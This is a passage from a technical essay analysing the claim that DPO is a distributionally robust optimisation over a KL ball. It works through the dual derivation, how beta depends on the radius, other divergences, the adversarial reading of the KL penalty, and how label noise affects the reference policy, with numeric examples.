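$$\min_{\beta\ge0,\,\alpha}\;\max_{L\ge0}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[rL]-\beta\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\phi(L)]-\eta\big)+\alpha\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[L]-1\big)\Big\}.$$

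Putting the minimum outside the maximum is valid only if the value stays the same. Hu and Hong (2013) proved in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* that it does for KL balls, as long as extremely high values of the maximised quantity are rare enough. Any bounded reward meets this condition.

Collecting the terms in $L$ gives

$$\beta\eta-\alpha+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\!\left[\frac{r+\alpha}{\beta}\,L-\phi(L)\right].$$

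Each response now has its own term, so its best weight can be found without looking at the others. The largest value of $st-\phi(t)$ over all $t$ is the convex conjugate of $\phi$, written $\phi^*(s)$. For KL the slope of $\phi$ is $\log t$, so the maximum is at $t=e^s$ and the conjugate is $e^s-1$. Setting $s=(r+\alpha)/\beta$ gives the best weight, $L^*=\exp((r+\alpha)/\beta)$. These weights average one only if $\alpha=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\exp(r/\beta)]$, and so

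$$L^*(y)=\frac{\exp(r(y)/\beta)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\exp(r/\beta)]}.$$

This is the same exponential reweighting that solves the familiar objective with a KL penalty. Substituting it back leaves a problem in one variable, the dual:

$$\min_{\beta\ge0}\;\Big\{\beta\eta+\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[\exp(r/\beta)\big]\Big\}.$$

The slope of this function with respect to $\beta$ is $\eta$ minus the KL divergence of the reweighted policy from the reference policy. At a minimum with $\beta>0$ the slope is zero, so the divergence equals the radius $\eta$. The minimising $\beta$ is the marginal value of the radius, so a small increase in $\eta$ raises the best achievable reward by about $\beta$ times that increase.

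*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that the two versions are equivalent in general, in the sense that a policy that is optimal for some radius is also optimal for some penalty, and vice versa. In practice, they differ in what developers hold fixed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes much of the research on regularisation as a question of how to use a "KL budget". *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) reports that in reinforcement learning, developers often adjust $\beta$ during training to keep the divergence near a target. This comes close to fixing a radius. In DPO, they choose $\beta$ in advance and find out the divergence afterwards.

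The derivation also assumes the policy can be any distribution, but a neural network can represent only some distributions, and the problem is no longer concave in the network's parameters. Practical methods for constrained tuning therefore alternate between improving the policy and adjusting the multipliers, as *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) explains.

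### Recovering DPO

Taking logarithms of the optimal weight and solving for the reward gives $r=\beta\log L^*+\beta\log Z(x)$, where $Z(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\exp(r/\beta)]$. Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss from this expression, which is also the main content of the first theorem that Wu and colleagues prove.

RM-DRO therefore produces no new training algorithm under KL. Each value of $\beta$ in DPO corresponds to some radius, and the DPO loss is the same whether or not anyone computes that radius. Wu and colleagues present the result as a new way to understand DPO, and its contribution is an interpretation of $\beta$.

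### How the radius sets beta

Raising $\eta$ lowers the optimal $\beta$, because a policy must put more weight on high rewards to reach a greater divergence. Wu and colleagues also give an explicit formula:

$$\beta^*(\eta)=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{ref}}[r]}{2\eta}},$$

where the variance is that of the reward under the reference policy. They write it with an equals sign and credit a lemma by Faury, Tanielian and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization*. The original lemma says only that the optimal value "can be approximated" this way.

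The proof expands the logarithm in the dual to second order:

$$\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[\exp(r/\beta)\big]\approx\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r]}{\beta}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{ref}}[r]}{2\beta^2}.$$

The dual becomes approximately $\beta\eta+\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r]+\mathrm{Var}_{\text{ref}}[r]/(2\beta)$, and setting its slope to zero gives the formula. The expansion drops terms in $1/\beta^3$ and beyond, which are small when $\beta$ is large compared with the spread of rewards, as it is when the radius is small.

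The error is easy to see with two equally likely responses whose rewards are 1 and 0. The mean reward is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25. The exact solution assigns probability $\sigma(1/\beta)$ to the better response, with $\beta$ chosen so that the KL divergence equals the radius.

| Radius $\eta$ | $\beta$ from the formula | Exact $\beta$ | Probability of the better response at the exact $\beta$ | KL reached with the formula's $\beta$ |
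|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.50 | 2.47 | 0.60 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 1.12 | 1.06 | 0.72 | 0.091 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

At a radius of 0.02 the formula is almost exact. At 0.5 it gives a $\beta$ about 1.5 times the exact value, and the resulting policy would use only two thirds of the permitted divergence. The last row shows a limit that Hu and Hong derive. If the reference policy gives the best-scoring response with probability $\kappa$, the exact $\beta$ reaches zero once the radius reaches $\log(1/\kappa)$, which is $\log 2\approx0.69$ here. From that radius on, the policy always gives the best-scoring response, so enlarging the ball changes nothing. The formula does not reproduce this limit because it stays positive at every finite radius.

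The formula can also underestimate $\beta$. In the kettle example, the reference policy gives the good answer with probability 0.2 and the reward gap is one point. The exact value for a radius of 0.109 is $\beta=1$, but the formula gives 0.86 because it ignores the skew of the reward distribution. Here the high reward is rare, so a given $\beta$ produces more divergence than an estimate based on variance alone.

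If rewards follow a normal distribution under the reference policy, the second-order expansion and the formula are both exact at any radius. Rewards for real responses vary more smoothly than a coin toss, but language models often move far from the reference policy during tuning. Wu and colleagues measured a KL divergence of 8.32 for a DPO policy trained on HH with $\beta=0.1$ and 40% of the labels flipped. Under the normal assumption, an optimal policy at that divergence has an average reward about four standard deviations above the reference policy's. The formula is then accurate only if the reward distribution stays close to normal that far into its tail, where an ordinary sample contains almost no responses.

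The approximation suits its original setting better. Faury and colleagues study how to improve a system, such as one that places advertisements, from logs of an earlier system's choices. Their ball surrounds the logged data, and the distribution within it is chosen to maximise a cost. Their guarantee uses a radius inversely proportional to the number of records, about 0.004 for a thousand records at 95% confidence, so a small-radius formula is a natural choice. A ball around a reference policy has no similar reason to shrink as data accumulate. They used the formula to update the temperature, their name for $\beta$, during training, and this gave a lower average test loss than a fixed temperature on all four of their datasets.

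Wu and colleagues call $\beta$ a "noise reflector". They argue that a noisier reference policy needs a larger search space, and therefore a larger radius $\eta$ and a smaller $\beta$. The dual implies that $\beta$ shrinks as $\eta$ grows if the reward distribution stays the same. But the derivation doesn't imply that a noisier reference policy needs a larger $\eta$, which is advice about how to choose the radius.

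Noise also changes the variance. Suppose one reference policy gives the better of two responses 90% of the time and another gives it only 50% of the time. At a radius of 0.02, the exact $\beta$ is 1.19 for the first and 2.47 for the second, so the worse reference policy has the larger $\beta$ when the radius is fixed. Developers can use $\beta$ as a gauge of noise only if they increase the radius enough to outweigh this effect. Wu and colleagues' reading therefore rests on their experiments, in which noisier fine-tuning data favoured a smaller $\beta$.

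### Other divergences

The same steps work for other $\phi$-divergences, with a different conjugate. Setting the slope of $\frac{r+\alpha}{\beta}L-\phi(L)$ to zero gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\phi'\!\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)-\alpha.$$

For KL, $\phi'$ is the logarithm, which gives DPO. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had already derived this relation in *Beyond Reverse KL* and used it to build a family of methods called $f$-DPO. Their loss replaces each log-ratio in DPO with $\phi'$ of the ratio, and the constant $\alpha$ cancels as before.

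Wu and colleagues state the result for a general $\phi$-divergence, but the theorem they cite requires the reference policy to give every valid response positive probability, and $\phi'$ to be invertible and undefined at zero. The last condition matters because probabilities can't be negative. Under KL, $\phi'$ falls without limit as a response's probability approaches zero, so the optimal policy never gives a response zero probability. Under chi-squared divergence, $\phi'(t)=2(t-1)$ is $-2$ at zero, so the optimal policy may give some responses zero probability.

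In the two-response example with a chi-squared penalty and $\beta=0.1$, the best policy gives the better response every time, so the weights are 2 and 0. Inverting the formula then gives a reward gap of $0.1\times(2-(-2))=0.4$, although the true gap is 1. The error arises because the constraint against negative probabilities adds a multiplier for the dropped response. This multiplier differs between responses, so it does not cancel. Total variation also fails, since its $\phi'$ takes only two values and has no inverse. Jensen-Shannon divergence, forward KL (which swaps the two policies) and the $\alpha$-divergences with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 all meet the conditions.

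Additional constraints on the policy can cause the same problem under ordinary KL. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) derives an extra term for each response in that case, and the simple inversion no longer holds.

Wang and colleagues wanted alternatives to KL because tuning with it tends to make a model's outputs less varied. On HH, with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, KL gave the highest preference accuracy, 67.19%, and the least variety. Jensen-Shannon was close behind at 66.80%. The $\alpha$-divergences scored between 57% and 62%, and forward KL, which gave the most variety on most of the measures, scored 54.30%. (The $\alpha$ of these divergences is a number that selects a member of the family, and has nothing to do with the multiplier above.)

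Wu and colleagues dispute the conclusion that the divergence itself determines how well a policy matches preferences. Using the same dataset and base model, they measured win rates with $\beta=0.1$ for every divergence, then retuned $\beta$ for each. The table also shows how far the policy must lower a rejected response's log-probability to create an implicit reward gap of one point, if the preferred response's log-probability stays the same. These values are calculated from Wang and colleagues' formulas for $\phi'$.

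| Divergence | Win rate at $\beta=0.1$ | Required drop | Retuned $\beta$ | Win rate after retuning | Required drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 54.36% | 10.0 | 0.15 | 55.40% | 6.7 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 54.36% | 10.7 | 0.05 | 54.75% | 20.7 |
| $\alpha=0.3$ | 45.02% | 4.6 | $10^{-4}$ | 54.59% | 26.7 |
| $\alpha=0.5$ | 44.06% | 3.6 | $10^{-6}$ | 56.60% | 26.2 |
| $\alpha=0.7$ | 41.17% | 3.0 | $10^{-6}$ | 58.45% | 19.2 |

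Retuning cuts the range of win rates from 13.2 points to 3.9, and $\alpha=0.7$ goes from last place to first. The required drops suggest that this is because, at $\beta=0.1$, an $\alpha$-divergence reaches a one-point gap after a small movement, and the loss then does little to move the policy further. KL and Jensen-Shannon need similar movements at that setting and have identical win rates. So using one value of $\beta$ does not compare the divergences at equal distances from the reference policy, and Wu and colleagues are right that the setting of $\beta$ accounts for much of the difference.

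This doesn't show that the divergences are interchangeable. Wang and colleagues reported a trade-off between accuracy and variety, but the retuned comparison measures only win rates, so the policies trained with $\alpha$-divergences may have become less varied as their win rates rose. The table also doesn't report the retuned policies' KL from the reference policy, so they may be at very different distances from it. Each win rate is a single figure without an interval, and the remaining differences are too small to rank the divergences.

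### Responses the reference policy never gives

A policy inside a KL ball can give good responses more often than the reference policy does, but it cannot give responses that the reference policy never gives, however high their reward. *Distortion of AI Alignment* points out that the penalised version of the objective has the same limitation.

Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the policy can still favour an unlikely response, but only with a large KL divergence. Suppose a good response has a reference probability of one in a million. Raising it to one half takes a KL divergence of at least 6.2, the value when the other responses keep their relative proportions. It also requires a reward lead of $13.8\beta$, which is 1.4 points at $\beta=0.1$ and 13.8 points at $\beta=1$. Reinforcement learning would have a further difficulty, because it learns from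 responses that the policy samples, and the policy would seldom sample this one.

### One beta and many prompts

Wu and colleagues write their constraint for the policy's responses to a prompt $x$, which suggests that the radius applies to each prompt separately. Their main proof takes two shortcuts, which have different consequences: it averages over prompts, and it uses one $\alpha$ and one $\beta$ for all of them.

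With a single $\alpha$, the weights average to one across the whole dataset but not for each prompt. Suppose there are two prompts with two equally likely responses each, and the rewards are 1 and 0 for the first prompt and 3 and 2 for the second. At $\beta=1$, the reweighted probabilities sum to 0.24 for the first prompt and 1.76 for the second. The usual derivation, as in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), avoids this by fixing a prompt and giving it its own normalisation multiplier. Wu and colleagues' shorter second proof also uses a separate $Z(x)$ for each prompt. The error does not affect DPO, because any per-prompt constant cancels when the loss compares two responses to the same prompt.

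A single $\beta$ limits the average divergence across prompts but lets the divergence on each prompt differ. Suppose a prompt has two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy. The optimal policy diverges more from the reference if the reward gap between them is 1 point than if it is 0.2.

| Constraint | $\beta$ for each prompt | Probability of the better response | KL for each prompt |
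|---|---|---|---|
| One $\beta$ | 1 and 1 | 0.73 and 0.55 | 0.111 and 0.005 |
| One radius for each prompt | 1.42 and 0.28 | 0.67 and 0.67 | 0.058 and 0.058 |

Both rows have the same average divergence. A common $\beta$ allocates most of it to the prompt where the choice matters more, which produces more total reward. Separate radii force the policy to move equally on both prompts, even though one preference is weak. A common $\beta$ is probably the better choice for ordinary tuning.

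Using a single $\beta$ fits less well with the idea that the radius measures noise. If a model's fine-tuning data were poor for medical questions and good for casual chat, the argument for a larger search space would apply only to the medical questions, but $\beta$ is the same for both. The divergence it permits on a prompt depends on the rewards and reference probabilities for that prompt, regardless of the quality of the fine-tuning data.

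### The reward loss does not change

RM-DRO searches over policies under a fixed reward and, despite its name, does not change reward modelling. Standard reward modelling searches over rewards, so the two are not competing ways to fit the same data.

Wrong labels therefore affect the reward model exactly as before. If errors have reversed the rewards in the two-response example, the policy moves towards the worse response, and it moves further when the radius is larger. The worse response has a probability of 0.60 at a radius of 0.02 and 0.95 at a radius of 0.5. A large radius suits an unreliable reference policy and a reliable reward model. When both are unreliable, the reference policy is a reason for a larger radius and the reward model is a reason for a smaller one.

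Even a small radius gives little protection against rare, extreme errors in the reward. Suppose a reward model gives ordinary responses about zero points but wrongly gives 1,000 to a nonsensical response that the reference policy produces once in a million times. Raising the probability of the nonsensical response to one in a thousand increases the expected reward by about one point and requires a KL divergence of only 0.006. In the limiting case, where the maximised quantity has a heavy right tail, Hu and Hong prove that its highest expectation within a KL ball is infinite for every positive radius. *Catastrophic Goodhart* describes the corresponding problem in tuning, where a KL penalty does not mitigate heavy-tailed errors in the reward.

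DPO merges the two stages, but changing $\beta$ still doesn't correct the labels. For the pair whose reward gap shrank from 2.20 to 1.05 because of random flips, DPO with plentiful data and a flexible policy fits the smaller gap at every value of $\beta$. $\beta$ only sets how far the policy moves to fit that gap, with a difference between the two log-ratios of 10.5 at $\beta=0.1$ and 2.1 at $\beta=0.5$.

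Wu and colleagues found the same weakness in practice. When they flipped 40% of the comparisons in the IMDb task, lowering $\beta$ did not restore the performance DPO had with clean labels.

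## Whether the objective is a worst case

For a learner who wants reward, the worst distribution in the divergence ball is the one that earns least. Yet Wu and colleagues describe RM-DRO, which picks the policy that earns most, as optimising for the "worst-case noise distribution". The example with two equally likely responses, worth 1 and 0, shows how far apart the two are. The reference policy earns 0.50 on average, and the other policies in the ball fall between these limits:

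| Radius $\eta$ | Worst policy in the ball | Best policy in the ball |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

RM-DRO returns the policy in the last column. At a radius of 0.5, that policy gives the better response 95% of the time, whereas a literal worst case would give it 5%.

The confusion probably comes from a change of sign. When Wu and colleagues define DRO in general, they maximise a loss, which hurts the learner. In RM-DRO they replace the loss with a reward but still maximise. They then define the worst-case distribution as the one that "maximizes risk" within the divergence limit. If risk means low reward, that distribution is the policy earning 0.05. The lemma of Faury and colleagues avoids this problem because it concerns a cost.

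### The two-phase defence

In an appendix comparing DPO with DRO, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that DRO has both a minimum and a maximum, and look for the missing minimum elsewhere in the tuning pipeline. They find it in reward modelling, where developers minimise the log loss. The maximum comes afterwards, when developers tune the policy. Their comparison runs as follows:

| | DRO | DPO, according to Wu and colleagues |
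|---|---|---|
| Unreliable starting point | The training data | The reference policy |
| Maximum | Search near the training data, usually for a high loss | Search near the reference policy for a high reward |
| Minimum | Fit the model to the resulting distribution | Fit the Bradley-Terry model to the resulting reward |

DPO substitutes the closed-form policy into the log loss, so only the minimum appears in its formula. Wu and colleagues regard the maximum as implicit in that substitution. They also say that the quantity DRO maximises varies between applications.

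The two methods have similar motivations, since both start from a distribution that may be poor and search nearby, but their optimization problems differ. DRO minimizes and maximizes the same loss, while here the minimum applies to the log loss and the maximum to the expected reward. The policy doesn't appear in the log loss of a separate reward model, so no choice of policy can make that model's task harder. After DPO's substitution, the policy does appear in the loss, but training chooses the policy to lower that loss, and no step maximizes it.

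The radius also has the wrong effect for a worst-case objective. In DRO, a larger ball gives the adversary more distributions to choose from, so the learner's guaranteed result can only get worse. In RM-DRO, a larger ball can only improve the result, which rises from 0.60 to 0.95 in the example.

The maximum also doesn't provide the guarantee that DRO does. RM-DRO's value of 0.95 is the most that any policy in the ball can earn, and the reference policy, which is one of them, earns only 0.50. It's hard to see what a guarantee over this ball would cover, because developers choose the tuned policy themselves and don't have to guess which one they will get.

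RM-DRO is therefore an example of what Kuhn and colleagues call the optimistic counterpart of DRO. A wider search may still be good advice, but the theoretical argument for it is weak. The last step of Wu and colleagues' formal proof concludes that DPO resists pointwise noise because DRO optimises for the worst-case perturbation, but RM-DRO has no such perturbation.

### A true worst case around a policy

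*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Smirnova, Dohmatob and Mary, 2019) uses the same kind of ball in the pessimistic direction. The paper considers an agent, such as a robot or a recommendation system, that learns by trying actions. The agent estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$, the total reward it expects after taking that action. Early estimates rest on few observations, so the agent may overestimate a dangerous action, take it and cause damage.

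Their remedy is to evaluate the policy as if it behaved somewhat worse than it does. Around the sampling policy $\pi$, which chooses the agent's actions, they place a KL ball of radius $\epsilon(s)$ in each state, and use the lowest value in the ball:

$$\min_{\tilde\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\tilde\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\tilde\pi\,\|\,\pi)\le\epsilon(s).$$

The solution is an adversarial policy,

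$$\pi^{\epsilon}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(-Q(s,a)/\lambda(s)\big),$$

where the multiplier $\lambda(s)$ has the same role as $\beta$. Apart from the notation, the only difference from the RM-DRO solution is the minus sign, which makes bad actions more likely instead of good ones. For the two responses at a radius of 0.5, $\lambda$ is 0.34 and the adversarial policy gives the better response 5% of the time.

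Training alternates between improving the policy using the current value estimates and updating those estimates using the adversarial policy. Smirnova and colleagues prove that the resulting estimates never exceed those from exact evaluation. They also shrink the radius as the agent visits a state more often, so the method becomes less cautious and the policy still converges to the optimum. This radius is clearly linked to uncertainty because it measures how little the agent has seen.

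In Smirnova and colleagues' convergence theorem, the radius is zero for any state that has received less than an equal share of the visits, so the method adds no caution where the agent's estimates are weakest. The basic version also gives little protection if the improvement step always takes the action with the highest estimated value, because a KL ball around a policy that always takes one action contains only that policy. They extend the method to policies that keep some randomness, so the adversary has other policies to choose from.

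Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, study the value of the KL-penalised objective, written here as $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\exp(r/\beta)]$. This value approaches the highest reward as $\beta$ falls to zero from above, the average reward as $\beta$ becomes very large, and the lowest reward as $\beta$ rises to zero from below. They describe the objective as cooperative when $\beta$ is positive and adversarial when it is negative. RM-DRO is on the cooperative side, and the policy of Smirnova and colleagues is on the adversarial side.

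### The adversary in the KL penalty

There is nevertheless a worst case in the usual KL-penalised objective. The adversary in it changes the rewards and leaves the policy alone. For any policy $\pi$ and any $\beta>0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\min_{r'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r']\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[\exp\!\big((r-r')/\beta\big)\big]\le1.$$

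The left side is the objective developers maximise in tuning. The right side is the lowest expected reward $\pi$ can get when an adversary may replace $r$ with any $r'$ in a certain set. The same policy maximises both sides.

To prove this, let $\Delta=r-r'$ be the amount the adversary takes from each response, with a negative $\Delta$ meaning a rise in reward. The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), so

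$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\Delta]}{\beta}-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log\!\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}\,e^{\Delta/\beta}\right)\right]\le\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{\Delta/\beta}\big]\le0.$$

The adversary can therefore lower the expected reward by no more than $\beta$ times the KL divergence. It reaches that limit with

$$\Delta(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

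This choice satisfies the constraint exactly, because $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}]=1$. The adversary lowers the reward of every response that tuning has made more likely and raises it for every response that tuning has made less likely.

The table applies this to the two-response example with $\beta=0.5$. Each row lists a policy and the rewards the adversary would choose against it.

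| Probability of the better response | Expected reward before the change | New reward of the better response | New reward of the worse response | Expected reward after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (reference policy) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| 0.88 (optimal policy) | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 | No upper limit | 0.65 |

A policy that always gives the better response has the highest expected reward before the adversary changes the rewards, but the adversary can lower that to 0.65. The adversary raises the reward of the response the policy never gives, which doesn't increase the policy's expected reward and lets the adversary cut the other response's reward further. The policy that gives the better response 88% of the time has the highest expected reward after the change.

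Against that policy, the adversary makes both responses worth about 0.72. For any number of responses, the closed form of the optimal policy implies that the adversary's cut is $\Delta=r-\beta\log Z$, which leaves every response worth $\beta\log Z$. Ortega and Lee call this result indifference. At the adversary's rewards, the learner gains nothing by switching between responses, a standard feature of equilibrium in game theory.

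RM-DRO produces the same policies as the KL-penalised objective, so its policies have this protection too. At a radius of 0.5, $\beta$ is 0.34 and the policy earns at least 0.78 under every reward in the corresponding set. The best policy in the ball around the reference policy is therefore also the best response to an adversary, as long as the adversary changes the reward.

This kind of robustness decreases as the radius grows, whereas the kind Wu and colleagues have in mind increases. A larger radius means a smaller $\beta$, which makes the set of rewards smaller. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the set shrinks towards rewards that are at least as high as the original for every response, which gives no protection. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the set expands towards every reward whose average under the reference policy is at least as high as the original reward's.

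### What the reinforcement learning papers prove

Several papers in reinforcement learning develop this result for agents that make a series of decisions. In *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) prove a version for any convex penalty on the policy. The adversary may choose any reward but is penalized for departing from the original. If the policy's penalty is entropy, the adversary's penalty grows exponentially. The paper also proves that the policy learned with the convex penalty is optimal for the adversary's reward. This second result has little content for a single choice between responses, because the adversary makes every response worth the same and so every policy is optimal.

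Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, study a learner that earns a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. They describe the robust set as rewards that are not too much smaller than the original. In one robot experiment, they trained policies to push an object to a goal and added an obstacle only at test time. The policy trained with the bonus had learned many routes and often got around the obstacle, while a standard policy had learned only one route and almost always hit it. This illustrates the value of keeping alternatives, though the experiment changed the surroundings and not the reward.

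*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) derives the set in the form used here, with the reference policy inside the constraint. They argue that the reference policy matters. With an entropy bonus alone, the adversary's best choice never lowers a reward. In the two-response example with $\beta=0.5$, the entropy bonus gives the same policy as the KL penalty but a value of 1.06, which is higher than either original reward. That value is a lower bound only for rewards that the adversary has already raised, so it does not protect against rewards that are too high. The KL version includes the original reward in the set and lets the adversary lower rewards.

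So the same policy can come with different guarantees, depending on how one writes the penalty. Even the KL penalty doesn't determine a unique set of possible rewards. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) starts from such a set and derives the penalty from it. According to Brekelmans and colleagues, the set it uses for the KL penalty gives the same worst-case objective as their own set, but is smaller and has a different shape.

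Conversely, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for any collection of possible rewards, some single reward combined with an entropy bonus leads to the robust policy. The proof sets this reward to the logarithm of the robust policy's probabilities. Developers must therefore solve the robust problem before they can construct the reward, so the theorem doesn't save work for those who know which reward errors they fear.

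### Which reward errors the set covers

Under the constraint, the adversary can lower some rewards only by raising others. With two equally likely responses and $\beta=0.5$, lowering the reward of the better response by 0.2 requires raising that of the worse one by at least 0.34, and lowering it by 0.3 requires a rise of at least 0.86. The set of allowed changes therefore suits a reward model that exaggerates the difference between responses, overrating the response it ranks higher and underrating the other. Brekelmans and colleagues show the same pattern in a grid world where an agent earns 5 points for reaching a pill and loses 1 point for stepping in water. Next to the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving towards it and raises the reward for moving towards the water.

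The set excludes the case where the reward model overrates only one response, because if the adversary lowers one reward and leaves the rest unchanged, the average in the constraint exceeds one, however small the reduction. Suppose the true rewards in the example are both 0 and the reward model has overrated one response by a point. The tuned policy then earns 0, below the supposed floor of 0.72.

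The adversary can lower a response's reward by at most $\beta\log(1/q)$, where $q$ is the response's probability under the reference policy, even if it raises the rewards of other responses without limit. For one of two equally likely responses, this limit is 0.35 at $\beta=0.5$. For a response that the reference policy gives once in a million times, it is 13.8 at $\beta=1$ and 1.4 at $\beta=0.1$. The adversary therefore cannot correct the mistaken reward of 1,000 in the earlier example of a nonsensical response. At $\beta=1$ it could lower that reward only to about 986, and tuning would still favour the nonsensical response almost exclusively.

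The set also depends on the absolute level of each reward, which is a problem because comparisons determine only differences. Suppose wrong labels have reversed the preference, so that the true rewards are 0 and 1 instead of 1 and 0. This reward lies outside the set, and the policy tuned at $\beta=0.5$ earns 0.12. Adding 0.7 to both true rewards changes no preference but moves the reward inside the set. The tuned policy then earns 0.82, which meets the guarantee of 0.72 but is less than the 1.20 that the reference policy would earn.

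The set also doesn't reflect how much evidence supports the reward. Its limits depend on $\beta$ and the reference policy, so they are the same whether the reward model was trained on thousands of similar comparisons or none. An adversary built from the reward model's uncertainty could reduce rewards more where comparisons are scarce. The experiments of Brekelmans and colleagues use a single choice and a grid world, both with known rewards, so they don't measure how often the errors of a reward model fitted to human labels fall inside the set.

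## Noise in the supervised reference model

Fine-tuning data also contain errors, and Wu and colleagues believe DPO can withstand these errors by searching a wider divergence ball. Simple algebra shows how wide the ball would have to be, but it is harder to tell whether this explains their experimental results.

### From a flipped label to a bad target

Whether a wrong preference label affects the reference policy depends on where the fine-tuning data come from. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) report in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that some developers fine-tune on separate instruction datasets, which a flipped preference label cannot affect. Others fine-tune on the preferred responses from the comparisons they later use for preference tuning, so one flipped label affects both stages. Suppose a user asks how to descale a kettle, and an annotator marks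 a history of kettles as better than the instructions. Fine-tuning teaches the model to write the history, and preference tuning then teaches the reward model, or the policy under DPO, to prefer it.

Noise affects reward modelling and supervised fine-tuning differently. A flipped comparison pushes the reward in the opposite direction to a correct one, so it cancels some of the effect of the correct labels. The fine-tuning loss contains no rejected response, so a bad target makes the bad response more likely rather than cancelling the effect of good targets.

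With plentiful data and a flexible model, supervised fine-tuning reproduces the distribution of its targets. Suppose a share $e$ of the targets for a prompt is bad. Then

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}=(1-e)\,\pi_0+e\,\pi_{\text{bad}},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the clean model that fine-tuning would have produced from good targets alone, and $\pi_{\text{bad}}$ is the distribution of the bad targets. The formula assumes that flips occur at random, so that the remaining good targets are still a fair sample of what $\pi_0$ would write.

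### How far noise can move the reference policy

The mixture gives every response at least $1-e$ times its probability under the clean model. The ratio $\pi_0/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ therefore never exceeds $1/(1-e)$, and

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\pi_0(y)\log\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\le-\ln(1-e).$$

With natural logarithms, the limit on KL divergence is 0.22 nats when 20% of targets are bad and 0.51 nats when 40% are. The limit doesn't depend on how bad the bad targets are or how long the responses are. The same reasoning gives a limit of $e$ for total variation and $e/(1-e)$ for chi-squared divergence.

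A KL ball of radius $-\ln(1-e)$ around the noisy reference policy therefore contains the clean model. If the reward is right, the policy that RM-DRO picks is guaranteed to do at least as well as the clean model, though this guarantee involves no worst case.

The argument extends to tuned policies. For any policy $\pi$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)-\ln(1-e).$$

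A radius of $\eta-\ln(1-e)$ around the noisy model covers every policy that developers could have reached with a radius of $\eta$ around the clean one. This gives the missing reason for choosing a larger radius when the reference policy is noisier, and shows how much larger it needs to be.

A similar guarantee holds when developers fix $\beta$ instead of the radius. The optimal policy must score at least as well as $\pi_0$ on the penalised objective, so its expected reward can fall short of the clean model's by at most $-\beta\ln(1-e)$. With 40% bad targets and $\beta=0.1$, this limit is 0.05 points. So if the reward is right and training finds the optimum, tuning nearly makes up for the noise without a smaller $\beta$.

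These limits apply to each prompt separately, and the share of bad targets may vary between prompts. If half the prompts have 40% bad targets and the rest have none, the average limit is 0.26 nats, compared with 0.22 if every prompt has 20%. Most datasets have only one target per prompt. A model that memorised its targets would write only the bad response wherever the target was bad, and the limit there would be infinite. The average limit is therefore small only if the model blends what it learns from similar prompts.

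### A worse start needs a larger move

Suppose a prompt has one good and one bad response, whose rewards differ by one point. A clean reference policy gives the good response 80% of the time. Replacing half of the fine-tuning targets with the bad response lowers this to 40%. The KL divergence of the clean policy from the noisy one is then 0.33 nats, within the limit of 0.69 nats for $e=0.5$.

| Reference policy gives the good response | KL needed to reach 90% | $\beta$ that reaches 90% | KL needed to reach 100% |
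|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 0.04 | 1.23 | 0.22 |
| 40% of the time | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.92 |

The poorer reference policy needs a larger radius and a smaller $\beta$, as Wu and colleagues predict. But the calculation uses only how often the policy gives the good response, so a policy that did so 40% of the time because its developers had too little data or stopped training early would need the same radius and $\beta$.

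### The two pointwise-noise experiments

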